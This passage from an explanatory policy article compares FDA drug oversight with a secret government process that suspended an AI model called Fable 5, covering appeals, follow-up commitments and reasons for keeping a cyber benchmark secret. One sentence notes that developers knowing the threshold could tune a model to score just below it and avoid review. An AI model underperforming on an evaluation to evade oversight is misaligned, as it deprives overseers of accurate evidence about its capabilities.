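| Follow-up studies | The FDA can require them, but companies often finish late | The order requires none, and the framework's terms are unknown |

The FDA's own record is flawed. For decades it didn't publish its letters refusing to approve drugs, so doctors often couldn't learn its reasons. Its staff worked too closely with Biogen on aducanumab. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study the drugs further.

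The FDA's appeals can also be slow. Makena stayed on sale for four years after its failed trial, while the government got Fable 5 switched off within hours. A fast suspension makes sense if a hearing soon follows, but nobody had set one up for Fable 5. Anthropic resolved the matter through private talks in less than three weeks, but a small developer might have struggled to get a meeting.

A short consultation might also have prevented some of the disruption. The letter restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from American users and had to cut off everyone, including people using the model to defend American systems.

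For follow-up, Anthropic has promised to tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards and to share new safeguards for testing. That could help officials catch problems early. But it is one company's promise, and it doesn't include a study of whether the government's evaluations predicted any harm.

### What secrecy protects

The government has some good reasons for secrecy. Foreign hackers could learn from a published cyber benchmark which attacks American agencies fear most, and might find clues to weaknesses in the agencies' systems. Developers could train their models on the questions. If they knew the exact threshold, they could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid review. The Congressional Research Service adds that government files on advanced models could themselves attract attackers, which is a reason to limit who sees them. Officials also need some privacy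 to discuss a policy candidly before they adopt it.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, some of the scores and early drafts, but they are much weaker for the rules of the process. A hacker gains almost nothing from knowing how long a review takes, how officials choose trusted partners or how a developer can challenge a decision. The government could publish those rules while keeping the benchmark secret. It could also show the classified evidence to a judge or to outside experts with security clearances, and give the developer a summary to respond to.

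Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether models that score above the benchmark's threshold help attackers more than models that score below it. The NSA may be better placed than anyone to check this, because it can combine the scores with intelligence about real attacks, but the order doesn't direct it to.
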